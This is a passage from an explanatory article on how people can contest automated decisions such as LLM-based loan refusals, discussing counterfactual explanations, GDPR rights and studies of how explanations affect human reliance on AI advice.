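This is a strong argument for reviewing the refusal, but a weaker one for reversing it. The 30% is a property of the training procedure, and the refusal could still be correct. A lender that rents an LLM also cannot retrain it 100 times. It could compare several LLMs that perform equally well on its past cases, though this would be only a rough substitute.

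The second and most convincing kind of evidence is that the lender used wrong data. If the applicant proves that she earns 2,800 and the lender's system approves her at that figure, the lender can defend the refusal only by doubting its own model. To find such errors, people would need to see the data the lender used and run the system with corrected values. A counterfactual test is much more powerful in this case because the applicant chooses the change and can prove that the new value is correct.

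The third kind is information that the system never considered. If a program flags a student's work as cheating, she can show her professor earlier drafts and the document's version history. Similarly, Angela Lipps's bank records undermined the accusation against her without explaining the face match. Freiesleben and colleagues show that, on average, an ideal model with more information makes no more wrong decisions than one with less. In practice, a lender has no formula for weighing an unexpected document, so the applicant has to argue that it should change the result.

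Freiesleben and colleagues believe the GDPR arguably already gives people a right to all three kinds of evidence. The case is strongest for new information, since the GDPR lets people express their point of view on an automated decision, and for the stored data, which people have a right to see. The case for access to the system is more doubtful. The CJEU said that a company might tell someone how different data would have changed the result, which is less than letting that person try out changes. Lenders could also object to the cost, and to the risk that outsiders would reconstruct a proprietary model from its outputs. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if an operator can't support challenges, perhaps it shouldn't automate the decision.

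### Who has to find the mistake

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* reaches a partly similar conclusion from a different starting point. Huang and Grote define contestability as giving a person enough information to demand that someone revoke a decision. They distinguish it from recourse, which is advice on how to get a better decision next time, and from justification, which concerns whether an organization should use the model at all.

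Developers and operators must show that a model is reliable, and most people can leave the checking to experts. But a person who wants to contest a decision has to detect the error herself, so she needs information that a layperson can use. Huang and Grote think counterfactuals meet this need better than statistical explanations do. Psychologists find that children learn counterfactual reasoning, or reasoning about how the past could have gone differently, at some point between the ages of five and 12.

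However, they are pessimistic about a single counterfactual that the lender chooses. It is an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation, because nothing ensures that it involves the incorrect entry. They propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions.

How much this helps depends on what else the person knows. Someone who has to guess would need to ask 20 questions to change each of 20 entries once, and another 190 to change every pair. Someone who has already seen that the lender recorded 2,300 needs to ask only one. The two papers therefore support having the lender show people their data first and then let them test corrections.

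Neither proposal would reveal every cause of a wrong decision. For example, a parser could misread the LLM's answer even if all the data about the applicant were correct, and finding that error would take the operator's records.

### Who uses explanations

The people affected by decisions have rarely been the main users of explanations, although researchers often present explanations as a benefit to them. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed about 50 people from roughly 30 organizations. Most of the organizations that used explanation methods gave the results to their own machine-learning engineers, who used them to find faults in models. The interviews took place before the spread of LLMs and the newer EU laws, so they can't show who uses explanations today. But they help explain why some common methods suit engineers better than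 affected people such as borrowers.

Lawyers have also found explanations hard to use. In *The Explanation Dialogues* (2025), State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues showed explanations of a credit decision to legal experts, who answered a questionnaire and were interviewed about the GDPR. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. The study also discusses a conflict of interest: the lender chooses the explanation, but the applicant may want to use it against the lender. Applicants without legal training would probably find such explanations even harder to understand.

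Controlled experiments have mostly tested people who receive advice from an AI system and decide whether to follow it, as the loan officer or the police operator does, rather than the people affected by the decision. If explanations help those receiving the advice notice wrong outputs, the people affected benefit indirectly.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. All participants saw the same predictions, but only some saw the model's formula. Seeing a formula with few inputs made it easier to anticipate the model's predictions. But participants who saw the formula were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, such as an inflated price for a small apartment with an unusual number of bathrooms.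 The researchers think the extra detail overloaded people and distracted them from the odd apartment.

Professionals may do no better. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American hospital clinicians to find the causes of patients' breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. They then saw predictions from either an accurate model or a deliberately biased one, for example one biased towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Some also saw heat maps marking the parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on.

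| Help given | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 |
| Accurate model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

The heat maps should have exposed the bias, because they marked parts of the image that had nothing to do with the disease. But showing them recovered only about two of the 11 points lost, and even that gain could be due to chance. The clinicians worked on written cases in an online survey, and they might have been more careful with real patients. However, they were trained to recognize an irrelevant part of an X-ray, while a loan applicant, or a police officer looking at a similar map of a face, would not have comparable training.

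Explanations written by LLMs carry a different risk, because a fluent explanation can make an error harder to catch. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with an LLM's help. They relied more on the LLM's answer when it came with an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the LLM also gave sources, which readers can check, or when the explanation contradicted itself.

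Explanations help in some conditions. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 731 people who solved mazes with a simulated AI. People often accept wrong advice because checking it takes effort. On hard mazes, participants followed wrong advice less often when the explanation made checking the advice much easier than solving the maze alone. The explanation made little difference when checking took about as much effort with it as without it.

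By this measure, "we recorded your monthly income as 2,300" is a good explanation for an applicant because she can compare the figure with her payslip in seconds. "Income contributed 40% to your score" gives her nothing to compare. A police operator told that the software had placed the eyes wrongly could check by looking at the photograph, but would have no similar way to check a claim that two noses had similar embeddings.
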